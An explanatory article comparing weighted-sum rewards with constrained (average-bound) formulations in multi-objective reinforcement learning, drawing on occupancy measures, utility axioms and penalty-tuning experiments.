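# Constrained versus scalarised reward specification in multi-objective reinforcement learning

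## Rewards, costs and the two ways to combine them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot's controller or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number that the agent receives after each action, and the designer decides what earns it. Most research assumes a single such number, but many tasks have several objectives. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that should keep both its travel time and its fuel costs low.

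Often one objective is the main task and the rest are side objectives. For example, a delivery robot should deliver parcels and avoid breaking things on the way. The designer can combine these objectives in a weighted sum by subtracting a multiple of the damage from the delivery reward (linear scalarisation). Alternatively, the designer can have the robot maximise its delivery reward subject to a limit on average damage. The two methods are closely related mathematically, but they can lead to different behaviour.

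### Markov decision processes and expected return

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of:

- a set of states, such as the robot's position and battery level;
- a set of actions;
- the probability of each next state, given the present state and action;
- a reward for each pair of state and action;
- a probability distribution over starting states;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1.

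"Markov" refers to the transition probabilities. They depend on the present state and action only, and not on how the robot got there.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It is deterministic if it always picks the same action in a given state, and randomised if it gives probabilities to several. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. Policies can also depend on what happened earlier.

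Discounting makes later rewards count for less: a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 is worth 10 now, 9 one step later and about 3.5 ten steps later. The discounted total over one run is the return. Chance affects what happens, so the same policy earns different returns on different runs, and the usual goal is to maximise the average, the expected return:

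$$V_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

With only one reward, every policy has a single score. Roijers and colleagues restate a classical theorem that any MDP of this kind has at least one optimal policy that is both stationary and deterministic, so the agent needs neither memory nor randomness to act optimally. This guarantee does not hold for every problem with several signals.

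### Several signals at once

Suppose the designer adds costs $c_1, \dots, c_m$, which are signals to keep low, such as one unit per collision. Each has an expected return $V_{c_i}(\pi)$, defined by the same formula with $c_i$ in place of $r$. A cost is a reward with its sign flipped, so the same objectives can be written as either rewards or costs. Papers on multi-objective learning usually collect everything into a vector of rewards, while papers on safe reinforcement learning, which studies how to keep agents from doing harm, usually write one reward and several costs.

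The ranking of policies does change. If one policy delivers more parcels and another breaks fewer things, neither is better until somebody says how to trade parcels against breakages. Without that information, policies can only be partially ranked. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Roijers and colleagues apply the term to the policies, but *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reserves "Pareto set" for the policies and "Pareto front" for their outcomes, which is clearer. A designer who likes every objective has no reason to accept a dominated outcome. But the front can contain many outcomes, and choosing among them takes extra information, such as a set of weights or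 limits.

### Occupancy measures, and why every return is linear in them

The two ways of supplying that information are easier to compare after a change of variables. Rather than describing a policy by what it does in each state, one can describe it by where it spends its time. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time that it spends on each pair of state and action:

$$\omega_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P_\pi(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

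The sum is the expected number of visits to the pair, with later visits given less weight. Since $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$ equals $1/(1-\gamma)$, the factor $1-\gamma$ in front makes the shares add up to 1.

Now take any signal $r$ and write out its expected return. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* does this in three steps:

$$
\begin{aligned}
(1-\gamma)\,V_r(\pi) &= (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[r(s_t,a_t)] \\
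&= (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_{s,a} P_\pi(s_t=s,\ a_t=a)\, r(s,a) \\
&= \sum_{s,a} \omega_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line defines expected return. The second writes the average at each time step as a sum over pairs $(s,a)$. The third collects the terms that multiply $r(s,a)$, which together form the occupancy measure $\omega$. Up to a constant factor, an expected return is therefore the signal's value at each pair times the share of time spent there, summed over pairs, so it is linear in $\omega$. The same derivation holds for every cost, with the same $\omega$, because it doesn't depend on $r$ being the task reward.

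A function can be linear in $\omega$ without being linear in the policy, as *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) points out before it switches to occupancy measures. A two-state example from the blog post shows the difference. The agent starts in the left state, and at each step it can stay or move right. Once in the right state, it stays there. Let $\gamma = 0.9$.

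| Policy | Staying left | Moving right | Being on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Move at once | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Toss a fair coin at every step | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| Toss a fair coin once and stick to the result | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

An agent that tosses a coin at every step soon leaves, so its shares of time are far from halfway between those of the first two policies. If the agent tosses only once, its shares of time are exactly halfway between theirs, and so are its expected returns on every signal.

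Tossing once requires memory, because the agent has to remember the result. A stationary policy can match it all the same. Divide the share of time on each pair by the total share of time in that state:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\omega(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \omega(s,a')}$$

In the example this gives $0.5/0.55 = 10/11$, so an agent that stays with that probability at each step has the same occupancy measure as the one that tosses a single coin. The blog post proves that for any policy, including one that depends on the past, and any fixed starting distribution, some stationary policy has the same occupancy measure. That stationary policy therefore has the same expected return on the task and on every cost.

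Which occupancy measures can an agent achieve? Those that balance. The share of time in a state has to equal the share that comes from starting there plus the share that flows in from elsewhere:

$$\underbrace{\sum_a \omega(s,a)}_{\text{time in this state}} = \underbrace{(1-\gamma)\,\mu(s)}_{\text{starting there}} + \underbrace{\gamma \sum_{x,b} P(s \mid x,b)\,\omega(x,b)}_{\text{flowing in}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the starting distribution, and the last sum runs over every state $x$ and action $b$ that could come just before. There is one such linear equation per state. Milosevic and Scherf (2025) explain in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* that the solutions with no negative entries form a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces in which any mixture of two achievable points is also achievable. Finding the best policy for one reward is then a linear program,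 which means maximising a linear function over this polytope.

This program is more useful for reasoning than for training. It has one variable for every pair of state and action, which is 400 for a grid of 100 squares with four moves and far too many to handle for a robot with a camera. Milosevic and Scherf also stress that the mapping from a neural network's parameters to its occupancy measure is highly non-convex. An algorithm that adjusts those parameters step by step may therefore settle on a policy that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, even though the problem is convex in $\omega$.

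### The two problems

In the weighted-sum problem the designer picks a weight $w_i \ge 0$ for each cost, and training looks for

$$\max_\pi\ V_r(\pi) - \sum_{i=1}^m w_i\, V_{c_i}(\pi)$$

In the bounded problem the designer picks a limit $d_i$ for each cost, and training looks for

$$\max_\pi\ V_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, m$$

Each requirement in the second line is an average bound (also called a value constraint), and the whole problem is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. The standard treatment is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), a book about a single controller that minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on others, such as limits on delays and losses in a communication network. The weighted sum is a common choice in the separate literature on multi-objective decision-making that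 Roijers and colleagues surveyed, which starts from a vector of rewards with no main objective.

Linearity shows what each problem does to the polytope. Since every return is linear in $\omega$, the weighted sum of the returns equals the return of the weighted sum:

$$V_r(\pi) - \sum_i w_i V_{c_i}(\pi) = V_{\,r - \sum_i w_i c_i}(\pi)$$

The designer can therefore compute the single reward $r - \sum_i w_i c_i$ at every step and train any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on it. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the same identity on the condition that the reward and the cost share a discount factor. Roijers and colleagues scale their weights to add up to 1, which doesn't change the order of policies. For example, weights of 1 on the task and 3 on damage become 0.25 and 0.75.

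An average bound restricts the set of allowed policies without changing the objective. In terms of $\omega$, the bound is $\sum_{s,a} \omega(s,a)\, c_i(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)\, d_i$. This adds one linear inequality to those that define the polytope, so the scalarised and constrained problems are both linear programs. Changing a weight changes the direction of the objective vector, while changing a limit shifts one boundary of the feasible set.

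A policy is feasible if it meets every constraint. Roijers and colleagues call constrained objectives "fundamentally different from regular objectives" because any infeasible policy ranks below every feasible one, however well it does on the task. Under a weighted sum, enough extra task reward can make up for any amount of cost. A constrained problem has no feasible policy if even the lowest-cost policy exceeds the limit, whereas a weighted sum always has a best policy in a finite MDP.

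The limit applies to a discounted total, not a rate. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that averages one collision every 50 steps has an expected cost of $0.02/(1-0.99) = 2$, so a designer who accepts that rate should set the limit at 2. The limit also applies to an average over runs, so individual runs can exceed it while the policy remains feasible. Wachi and colleagues catalogue other kinds of constraint, such as a cap on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, but the average bound is one of the most popular forms in safe reinforcement learning. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) use it in their general statement of the problem in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

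### Multipliers

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms expect a reward and have no slot for a constraint. The usual way round this is to turn each constraint into a penalty whose size training adjusts. For a single cost, define

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = V_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(V_c(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

Here $\lambda$ is the multiplier and $L$ is the Lagrangian. Suppose an opponent picks $\lambda$ to minimise $L$. If the policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive and the opponent can make $L$ arbitrarily low by raising $\lambda$. If the policy meets the limit, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, which makes $L$ equal to the task return. A policy that does best against this opponent therefore solves the bounded problem.

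In practice the training program plays both sides. It improves the policy for the current $\lambda$, estimates the policy's expected cost, and then updates the multiplier by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(V_c(\pi) - d)\bigr)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. Take a limit of 0.5 and a step size of 2. If the current policy has an expected cost of 0.8, the multiplier rises by 0.6. If the cost later drops to 0.3, the multiplier falls by 0.4, unless it reaches zero first.

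While $\lambda$ is fixed, the term $\lambda d$ is a constant that no policy can affect, so the agent maximises the return of $r - \lambda c$, which is the weighted-sum problem with $w = \lambda$. At any given moment in training, an agent under a bound therefore has a reward of the same form as an agent with a fixed weight. The difference is that the designer chooses the fixed weight in advance, while under a bound an update rule adjusts $\lambda$ in response to measured cost.

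### Three routes for a delivery robot

A small example illustrates most of the argument between the two approaches. A delivery robot chooses one of three routes for each parcel. The fast route goes through a crowded workshop, the slow one goes round the outside of the building, and the medium one is a compromise.

| Route | Task reward | Damage cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 1 |
| Medium | 6 | 0.5 |
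| Slow | 4 | 0 |

Each delivery is a single decision, so discounting doesn't matter, and the numbers in the table for each route are the expected returns of always taking it. No route dominates another, because routes with higher reward also cause more damage. A policy consists of three probabilities, $p_F$, $p_M$ and $p_S$, that add up to 1, and these are also its occupancy measure.

Under a weighted sum, the designer states a price $w$ for one unit of damage, in units of task reward. The routes then score $10 - w$, $6 - 0.5w$ and $4$, and the robot has to maximise its average score:

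$$\max\ (10 - w)\,p_F + (6 - 0.5w)\,p_M + 4\,p_S$$

Under an average bound, the designer states how much damage per delivery is tolerable on average, $d$, and names no price. The robot has to earn as much task reward as it can within that allowance:

$$\max\ 10\,p_F + 6\,p_M + 4\,p_S \quad \text{subject to} \quad p_F + 0.5\,p_M \le d$$

With $d = 0.5$, always taking the medium route is feasible, but always taking the fast one is not. The robot can still take the fast route on some deliveries if it takes the slow one often enough on the others to stay within the limit.

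## The case for one summed reward

Supporters of a single reward think the designer of the delivery robot should set a penalty for damage and let the robot maximise the total reward. They hold that any consistent set of goals already implies such penalties, even if the designer has never worked them out. They add that a single reward is practical because most learning algorithms need exactly one number to learn from.

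### The reward hypothesis

The position goes back to Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. His reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. On this view, a task with several objectives is an ordinary task whose designer hasn't yet decided how to weigh them against each other. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, who disagree, recall Sutton saying that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem" after they gave a talk on multi-objective learning in 2015.

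Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further in *Reward is Enough* (2021), proposing that maximising reward could account for intelligence and all its associated abilities. They wrote little about multiple objectives, but they did claim that a single reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives", as well as trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues quote and dispute this passage in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022). Silver and colleagues also defended the single reward as the more general problem, arguing that a method for a special case, such as multi-objective learning, usually doesn't carry over to other cases, while a method for the general problem covers the special cases too.

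Vamplew and colleagues reply that vector rewards are the more general case, because a single reward is a vector with one entry. This is clearly right as a point about notation, but a supporter of summing can still claim that the extra problems vectors can express are not coherent goals. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) give the most complete argument for that claim in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They work out exactly which goals the hypothesis holds for, rather than endorsing or rejecting it.

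### Five conditions on a ranking

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a ranking of histories, where a history is the full record of what the agent observed and did. Since chance plays a part, the designer has to rank lotteries over histories, such as a 90% chance of a clean delivery and a 10% chance of a broken window. Write $A \succsim B$ if the designer likes lottery $A$ at least as much as $B$, and $A \sim B$ if the designer is indifferent between them. Write $pA + (1-p)B$ for the lottery that gives $A$ with probability $p$ and $B$ otherwise. The first four conditions, or axioms, come from the theory of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s:

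- Completeness: for any two lotteries, $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$. The designer may be indifferent, but may not decline to compare. Some philosophers think that certain values, such as justice and mercy, can't be compared at all, and this axiom rules that out.
- Transitivity: if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$. The ranking has no cycles.
- Independence: $A \succsim B$ exactly when $pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C$, for any $C$ and any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. A designer who prefers the slow route to the medium one should still prefer it if there is a 30% chance that the robot breaks down before it sets out.
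- Continuity: if $A \succsim B \succsim C$, then some probability $p$ makes the designer indifferent between $B$ and $pA + (1-p)C$. However bad $C$ is, a small enough chance of it is worth taking for the sake of something better than $B$.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking satisfies these four axioms if and only if it ranks lotteries by the average of some utility function $u$, which assigns a number to each history. Independence and continuity are the contentious axioms. Bowling and colleagues note that independence at first made people sceptical of the whole theory. Continuity excludes a designer who would not risk a worker's death, however small the chance, for any number of parcels. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) restates Melvin Hausner's theorem that without continuity the designer still maximises expected utility, but each utility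 is a list of numbers in strict order of priority.

A utility for whole histories must still be converted into a reward for each step. One could reward the agent at each step by the amount that step raised the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up to the right total, but computing them may require remembering the whole history. Bowling and colleagues therefore add a fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, under which the reward depends only on the latest observation and action.

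Let $t$ be a single step, and let $t \cdot A$ be the lottery $A$ with that step put in front. The idea is that putting the same step in front of two lotteries may shrink the difference between them but can't reverse it:

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\bigl[u(A) - u(B)\bigr], \qquad 0 \le \gamma(t) \le 1$$

An axiom about preferences shouldn't mention utilities, so Bowling and colleagues rearrange this. Moving the negative terms across and dividing by $1 + \gamma(t)$ turns each side into the average utility of a lottery, and the equation becomes a statement of indifference:

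$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A$$

For example, when $\gamma(t) = 1$ and a fair coin toss decides between two histories, one of which has to begin with a delay, the designer doesn't mind which history is delayed.

The reward then follows quickly. Let $B$ be the empty history, with utility 0, and let $r(t)$ be the utility of the single step $t$. The first equation becomes

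$$u(t \cdot A) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A)$$

Repeating this for each remaining step of the history gives a discounted sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues prove that a ranking satisfies all five axioms if and only if a reward and a discount of this form exist, and that the reward is unique up to a positive scale factor. The discount may differ from step to step, so the constant $\gamma$ of an ordinary MDP is a special case.

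Some ordinary goals violate the fifth axiom. Suppose a robot should return through a different door from the one it left by. If it leaves by the front, returning by the back is better, and vice versa. The choice of exit reverses the preference between the two ways of returning, which no $\gamma(t) \ge 0$ allows. The designer can easily fix this by including the exit door in the robot's observations. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel and others resolved a similar counterexample with this kind of construction.

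The theorem also depends on how preferences over histories are turned into preferences over policies. Bowling and colleagues assume that a designer prefers one policy to another if, from some time onwards, the designer always prefers the histories the first one produces. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, call this view natural but only one of several possible. Abel also co-authored the original theorem.

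Decades of psychological experiments have shown that people often violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues answer that what people want is separate from how well they pursue it. That is a fair answer for a designer willing to correct an inconsistent ranking once somebody points it out, but it is less helpful to one who cannot produce a ranking at all. Bowling and colleagues give the example of a driverless taxi that has to balance safety, timeliness and energy use. The theorem guarantees that a coherent ranking of the taxi's possible histories corresponds to some reward, but it doesn't help the designer form that ranking.

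### From one reward to a weighted sum

A designer usually starts with separate signals, such as parcels delivered and things broken, and nothing so far implies that the single reward has to be a weighted sum of them. The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 that fills this gap. Harsanyi's subject was a society whose members want different things. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, summarise the assumptions:

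1. Each member $i$ ranks lotteries by expected utility, with utility function $U_i$.
2. The group also ranks lotteries by expected utility, with utility function $U_G$.
3. If two lotteries give every member the same expected utility, they give the group the same expected utility.

The conclusion is that $U_G$ is a linear combination of the members' utilities. To see why, note that by the third assumption the group's expected utility is some function $F$ of the members' expected utilities, which we can collect in a list $v$. Now toss a biased coin between two lotteries with lists $v$ and $v'$. Every expected utility, the group's included, is an average over the coin toss, so

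$$F\bigl(pv + (1-p)v'\bigr) = p\,F(v) + (1-p)\,F(v')$$

A function with this property is a weighted sum plus a constant. If the designer's signals replace the members and the designer's overall judgement replaces the group, the result is a weighted sum of rewards. The three assumptions don't fix the signs of the weights, but a designer who prefers less damage when all else is equal must choose a weight that penalises damage.

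Harsanyi's theorem doesn't carry over directly to reinforcement learning. It assumes a finite set of outcomes and considers every lottery over them, but an agent may have infinitely many possible histories, and its policies may not produce every lottery over them. Skalse and Abate prove a version without these assumptions. If a single reward ranks policies the same way as a rule based on their expected return for each reward signal, then some weighted sum of those signals does too. They use this result to argue against single rewards, because it means no single reward can reproduce a nonlinear rule.

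In the delivery example, the designer can find the weight on damage by comparing the medium route with a gamble. Suppose the designer ranks fast above medium above slow, and considers the medium route exactly as good as a one-in-six chance of the fast route with the slow route otherwise. If each unit of damage subtracts $w$ from the score, the medium route scores $6 - 0.5w$ and the gamble scores $\tfrac{1}{6}(10 - w) + \tfrac{5}{6}\cdot 4 = 5 - \tfrac{w}{6}$. These are equal only if $w = 3$. On the summing view, the designer's preferences already implied this weight before the designer calculated it.

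Harsanyi's third assumption is the most open to criticism, because it makes the designer indifferent between a policy that always does half a unit of damage and one that does a full unit half of the time and none otherwise, if the task rewards are the same. A designer who fears large accidents more than frequent small ones would object, and would have to replace the damage signal with one that penalises large accidents disproportionately. This objection doesn't support using a bound on average damage instead, since such a bound also treats the two policies the same.

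### How an average bound breaks independence

Now rank the three routes under an average bound with a limit of 0.5. Always taking the fast route is infeasible, so slow beats fast, although it earns 4 to fast's 10. By independence, slow should still win if we mix both options with the same third one. Let the third option be the slow route itself, and let a fair coin do the mixing. Slow mixed with slow is still slow. Fast mixed with slow earns 7 on average and costs 0.5, which is just within the limit. The coin flip is therefore feasible and beats slow:

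$$\text{slow} \succ \text{fast}, \qquad\text{yet}\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{fast} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{slow} \;\succ\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{slow} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{slow}$$

Bowling and colleagues use a two-step task to construct the same kind of reversal. A weighted sum can't produce such a reversal, because the score of a mixture is always the average of the scores of its parts.

Supporters of summing consider this a substantive problem. Suppose the designer approves the coin flip, and the robot's toss selects the fast policy. Judged on its own, fast is worse than slow, so the ranking that favoured the coin flip also seems to favour ignoring its result. A supporter of bounds would answer that the limit applies to the average over many deliveries and shouldn't be used to judge a single delivery after the toss.

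Continuity fails too. The coin flip beats slow, and slow beats fast, so some mixture of the coin flip and fast should be exactly as good as slow. But the coin flip already uses up the whole allowance, and adding any chance of fast makes the mixture infeasible and hence worse than slow. With no such chance, the mixture is the coin flip itself, which is better than slow. There is no break-even point in between. (Bowling and colleagues give an example of this as well, but it contains a slip: they call one history infeasible when their own figures make it feasible.)

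A related objection to constraints does not depend on axioms. With a damage limit of 0.5, the best policy for the robot is to take the fast route on half of its deliveries and the slow route on the rest. If it takes the fast route on 51% of them, it earns slightly more (7.06) and causes slightly more damage (0.51), but it now ranks below a robot that never takes the fast route. Damage below the limit carries no penalty, so the constraint gives no reason to choose the less damaging of two feasible policies with the same task reward. People who dislike breakages usually dislike one just below the limit about as much as one just above it. A summed reward reflects this by giving damage a constant weight.

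The usual defence of bounds is that a limit expresses a requirement rather than a preference. A building's owner might let the robot in only if it averages no more than one unit of damage every two deliveries. The designer then has to meet that condition, whatever they think about breakages. The axioms govern preferences, so a requirement can violate them without being irrational.

This defence works when someone else set the limit and exceeding it is unacceptable. It is weak when the designer picked 0.5 only as a rough sign that damage matters, because the limit then does express a preference, which a penalty in the summed reward would represent more faithfully. Even a limit set by someone else may be less strict than it looks. If the owner would respond to a small excess with a fine, the designer can add the expected fine to the penalty for damage.

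Critics of the reward hypothesis accept the mathematics but draw the opposite conclusion. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) gives the example of an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a survival budget. Its best policy may be to forage half of the time. This preference violates independence, so if it reflects a genuine goal, it counts against the hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues conclude more cautiously that constrained problems do not always fit their notion of goals and purposes. Independence is a premise of the theorem, so the theorem cannot show whether that notion is too narrow.

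### Reproducing a policy with a single reward

A designer who rejects independence may still be able to use one reward if they only want the right final policy, because the reward then doesn't need to rank all the other policies correctly. Skalse and Abate show that every deterministic stationary policy is optimal under some reward. One such reward gives 0 when the agent takes the action the policy prescribes and $-1$ when it takes any other. Following the policy then earns a total of 0, and any departure from it lowers the total. More generally, a designer can list the acceptable actions in each state and give 0 for those and $-1$ for the rest. The optimal policies are then exactly those that take only listed actions.

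This result is weaker than it may seem, because the designer must already know the right actions, which leaves the agent little to learn. The reward is also not a weighted sum of the designer's signals. A reward of 0 for the medium route and $-1$ for the others would make the robot take the medium route, but it does not depend on parcels or damage, and it would be useless in a building with different routes.

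Randomised policies are a further exception. If two policies are both optimal for some reward, so is any mixture of them, and therefore no reward can have a randomised policy as its only optimum. Skalse and Abate give the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. Another example is the coin flip between the fast and slow routes, which a reward can make optimal only by making the two routes equally good.

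Skalse and Abate prefer a stricter test, under which a reward expresses a task only if it ranks all policies correctly. Training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly. A supporter of summing can accept this test, since a sum with the right weights passes it for any designer who satisfies Harsanyi's assumptions. Shakerinava and colleagues list the reliable comparison of suboptimal policies as an advantage of expected utility. The constrained problem, as usually stated, doesn't rank infeasible policies against each other, and early in training all the agent's policies may be infeasible.

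Shakerinava and colleagues also value expected utility because it separates the choice of reward from how the environment works. A designer can decide that a breakage is as bad as three undelivered parcels without knowing anything about the building. A sensible limit is harder to choose in advance. A limit of 0.5 has no effect in a building where even the fastest route is safe, and no policy can meet it in a building where every route exceeds it.

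### One signal and standard tools

The other argument is practical. Abel and Ho point out that rewards which depend only on the latest step suit dynamic programming, and therefore fit many existing planning and learning algorithms. Dynamic programming works out how good a state is from the reward available there and the values of the states that may come next, so the agent can learn from each step without waiting for the run to end. This remains true when the reward is a weighted sum of such rewards.

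A nonlinear rule may lose the step-by-step feedback that a summed reward can provide. In a post written in response to *Reward is Enough*, Vamplew and colleagues consider a rule that maximises one objective provided that the total on a second reaches a threshold. That total might reach the threshold and later fall below it, so nobody can score the run until it ends. If the designer turns this rule into a single reward, the agent receives zero at every step except the last, which gives it much less to learn from.

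The same post describes the linear weighted sum as the most widely used way to handle several objectives when an agent learns from one reward. It gives the example of gridworlds, simple test environments made of squares, where designers often subtract 1 from the reward at every time step to encourage speed and add a separate penalty for hitting a wall. Vamplew and colleagues, who would like this to change, concede that multi-objective methods generally need more computation, especially with many objectives, and have less mature software. They estimated at the time that such methods made up less than 1% of reinforcement learning research.

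The convenience of a single reward depends on finding good weights, though, and even if they exist in principle, finding them may take many training runs. Vamplew and colleagues warn that an agent's returns can vary highly nonlinearly with the weights, and that normalising the signals before adding them changes the effective weights again. In their experiments on avoiding side effects, tuning single-objective agents to reach a safe policy took far more time and effort on some problems than tuning multi-objective ones.

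## The case for putting limits on side objectives

Supporters of limits argue that good weights are hard to find. In their view, the designer of the delivery robot often knows how much damage is tolerable but rarely knows how many delivered parcels would make up for a unit of damage. The designer should therefore supply the tolerable amount and let training find the weight. This doesn't require rejecting the reward hypothesis, because their objection is about what a designer can work out before training. OpenAI's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) argues for limits and even cites the hypothesis to support its claim that cost functions can express a vast range of constraints.

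### Safety requirements and penalty weights

Ray and colleagues start from the safety engineering view that making a system safe means keeping it away from hazards, the circumstances that lead to harm. This requirement applies however well the system does its job, but a single reward mixes it with the task. They propose that designers write a reward for the task and separate costs for safety, and that researchers adopt the constrained MDP as their standard framework.

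A designer can keep the signals separate and still add them up with weights, so separate signals don't by themselves require limits. The argument against weights is that no formula converts a desired level of safety into the right penalty, so nobody can check a penalty before training. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing useful if it is too large. The delivery robot's average damage falls from 1 to 0 as the weight on damage passes 6. If the fast route earned 12 instead of 10, the drop would happen at 8, so the designer has to know what each route earns to predict the effect of a given weight.

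OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a plain-language companion to the paper, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and the pay is high enough, reckless driving can be profitable. Under a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, shows how much results can depend on the weight of a fixed penalty. A simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle, but the safe region was narrower than the circle. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot incurred very high costs. With a weight of 5, it kept costs down but never learned to earn any reward. An algorithm that recalculated the penalty at every update found a workable balance between reward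 and cost.

The problem grows with the number of side objectives. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) trained a video-game character to reach a goal under up to three requirements: look at a marker 90% of the time, stay off lava 99% of the time, and have energy left 99% of the time. They tried every combination of seven penalty weights per requirement, ranging from a tenth to ten times the main reward's scale.

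| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met every requirement and did well on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

Suitable weights may still exist for the third case, because the grid tried only seven values per weight. Roy and colleagues accept that expertise or a better search method would help. Their later agent, trained with multipliers and some additions described below, met five requirements and reached the goal. It trained for 10 million steps, compared with 3 million for each run in the grid, but the largest grid used about a billion steps in total.

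### What tuning a weight costs

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, make the fullest case against fixed weights. They write about deep learning in general, and their experiments use classifiers rather than reinforcement-learning agents. They give several reasons why weights are hard to choose:

- A weight has no meaning on its own, because it compares quantities that may have different units.
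- Its effect on the outcome is often nonlinear, as Vamplew and colleagues also warn.
- A weight that works for one model or task may fail on another.
- With several constraints, the designer has to choose all the weights together.

A limit is in the same units as the quantity it restricts. In Achiam's example, multiplying every task reward by ten leaves the best policy under a limit unchanged, but the matching penalty weight has to rise tenfold.

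In one experiment, Ramirez and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits while using at most 50% of its connections. They penalised the network's density, the share of connections in use, and searched for the right penalty weight by bisection. They tried a very low and a very high weight, then one in between, and kept narrowing the range until the density came within one percentage point of 50%.

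| Training run | Weight on density | Density reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

Ramirez and colleagues cite earlier work in which a constrained method solved the same problem in a single run. Their own search took seven runs to land close to the limit, though the second run already met it, using only a quarter of the connections. They kept searching because an unnecessarily sparse network may perform worse. In this experiment the extra sparsity hardly affected accuracy, which was at least 99.96% on the training data in every run. The search would matter more on a harder problem, where making the network sparser than the limit requires would noticeably reduce performance.

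The other experiment by Ramirez and colleagues shows such a drawback. They generated 400 points, half in each of two classes, and trained a linear classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. An accurate classifier would average about 50%, so the requirement conflicts with accuracy. They tried the same 20 numbers, from 0 to 100, both as fixed penalty weights and as step sizes for updating a multiplier.

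None of the 20 fixed weights produced the target average probability of 70%. The 14 smallest left it between 50% and 54%, and the other six raised it to 75% or more. With a multiplier, 15 of the 20 step sizes reached the target, at an accuracy of 84%. The closest fixed weight, 2.15, gave a probability of 75% and an accuracy of only 74%. The multiplier missed the target only at the five smallest step sizes. One was zero, which never changes the multiplier, and the other four were too small for it to rise far enough in time.

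Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer sweep between 1 and 2.15 might well find a weight that works, and the multiplier settled within that range, at about 1.83. The experiment therefore shows that a fixed weight must be nearly right, whereas any step size from about 0.002 to 100 was good enough, because the step size affects only how quickly training approaches the right weight. Reinforcement learning probably tolerates a narrower range of settings, since the agent has to estimate its costs from a limited number of noisy runs.

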